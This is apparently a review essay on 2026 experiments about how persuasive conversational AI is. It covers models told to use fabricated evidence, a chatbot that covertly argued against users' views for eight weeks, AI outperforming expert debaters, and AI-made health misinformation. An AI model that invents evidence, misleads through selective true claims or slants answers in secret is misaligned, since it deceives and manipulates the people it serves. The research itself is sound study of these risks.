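In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, models were 27% more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence than when simply told to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The most persuasive models and prompts also tended to be the least accurate, but the inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made them persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

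A claim seems to persuade people as long as it looks like a fact. If so, a ban on false claims should mainly weaken the side with fewer true ones. Suppose a chatbot is trying to convince Joan that beetroot juice can replace her blood pressure tablets. If it can lie, it can invent a trial in which 4,000 patients safely stopped their tablets. Otherwise, it has only a small trial in which the juice lowered blood pressure by four points, which is much weaker evidence for giving up medication. A chatbot arguing that Joan should keep taking her tablets loses nothing under the ban, because it can cite decades of real drug trials.

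The conversations fit this explanation fairly well. On average they contained almost as many relevant factual claims with the instruction as without it (12.0 and 12.6), so the model probably replaced invented evidence with true but weaker evidence. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, the model didn't really do so. It often started out in favour of the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate information. Belief in the theory fell by about 14 points in those conversations.

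The remaining rise of 4.6 points shows that true statements can mislead too. A chatbot could tell Joan that beetroot juice lowered blood pressure in a trial and that some tablets cause dizziness. Both statements are true, so a fact-checker who looked at them one at a time would find nothing wrong, but together they suggest a bad decision.

An instruction to avoid inaccuracies backfired when Peters and Chin-Yee asked models for summaries. It may have worked better here because a model can detect an invented witness more easily than a missing qualification.

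The instruction won't stop somebody who wants to mislead people, because they won't include it. Developers would have to build the same restriction into their models. At least one, OpenAI, has come close with GPT-5.2, which almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies in the fourth experiment. But Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the truth across the several recent models they tested. People with the right access can also remove a model's safeguards, as the retrained GPT-4o shows.

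### AI against skilled persuaders

People have always been able to argue for false claims, so AI adds more danger if it persuades better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in experiments with 6,923 people. In most of the experiments, participants had a text conversation about a British policy issue without being told whether their partner was human.

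| Human persuaders | Opinion change they caused, out of 100 | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for doing well. After two further sessions of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, they were still 4.1 points behind.

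The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters.

Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate and the feeling that the partner had lied was only 0.05. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common:

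0.05² = 0.0025, or 0.25%

The AI also raised the average donation by 21 pence when participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### Eight weeks of hints

In all these experiments, people were paid to discuss the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one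 openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The eight weeks of hints moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. These are equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, and the 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the hints were rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. To estimate the effect on people the hints did reach, Velez and colleagues divided the overall effect by the 51-percentage-point increase in the share who met at least one such argument:

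0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the hints must also have been weaker. They were typically 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open chat. People also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less keen to keep using it.

Both this study and the one with debaters measured opinions about what should happen, mostly on government policy, rather than beliefs about science. Such opinions can't be false in the way that a claim about a vaccine can. The advantage of having many facts probably applies to science too, since it appears in conversations about both policies and conspiracy theories. The reassuring result about hints may apply less well, because a chatbot needs an opening to mention basic income, while many people ask about their health directly.

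In a smaller test that comes closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, nearly half as much as the open conversation about basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Therefore, slanted answers to questions that people ask anyway seem a bigger risk for health information than hints in other conversations.

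### False claims about health and climate

Most experiments on false health content from AI measure whether people find it credible, as Lin and Zhang did with labelled posts. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people true and false medical information in different formats. People could generally tell the two apart, but they rated the false information as more credible when it appeared as a chatbot's answer or a forum post than as a news article.

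According to *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Spitale and colleagues found false health tweets by AI more persuasive than those by people. "Persuasive" overstates this result, because participants only judged whether the tweets were true. For *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), 99 Polish students each evaluated one AI dialogue about exercise and mental health. Some dialogues contained pseudoscience, such as the claim that exercise "detoxifies the brain". The sample was small, and evaluating someone else's conversation is different from changing one's own mind.

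In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot made small talk, told people something false about health or nutrition, and had them rate how much they believed it. A correction then came from the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot, or a web page. Because all three groups heard the false statement, the design is better suited to comparing corrections than to measuring how much belief the statement created.

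The best evidence on belief in false health claims may therefore come from the conspiracy experiments, where some participants chose theories about COVID-19 or the drug industry. The AI could raise or lower belief across topics, though by different amounts. Nobody seems to have published a similar test with false claims about climate change.

Ethics partly explains the gap. Spearing and colleagues chose economics because they didn't want to expose people to health misinformation that could harm them. Researchers who do test false health claims have to correct them before participants leave, so they can't find out how long an uncorrected belief would last.
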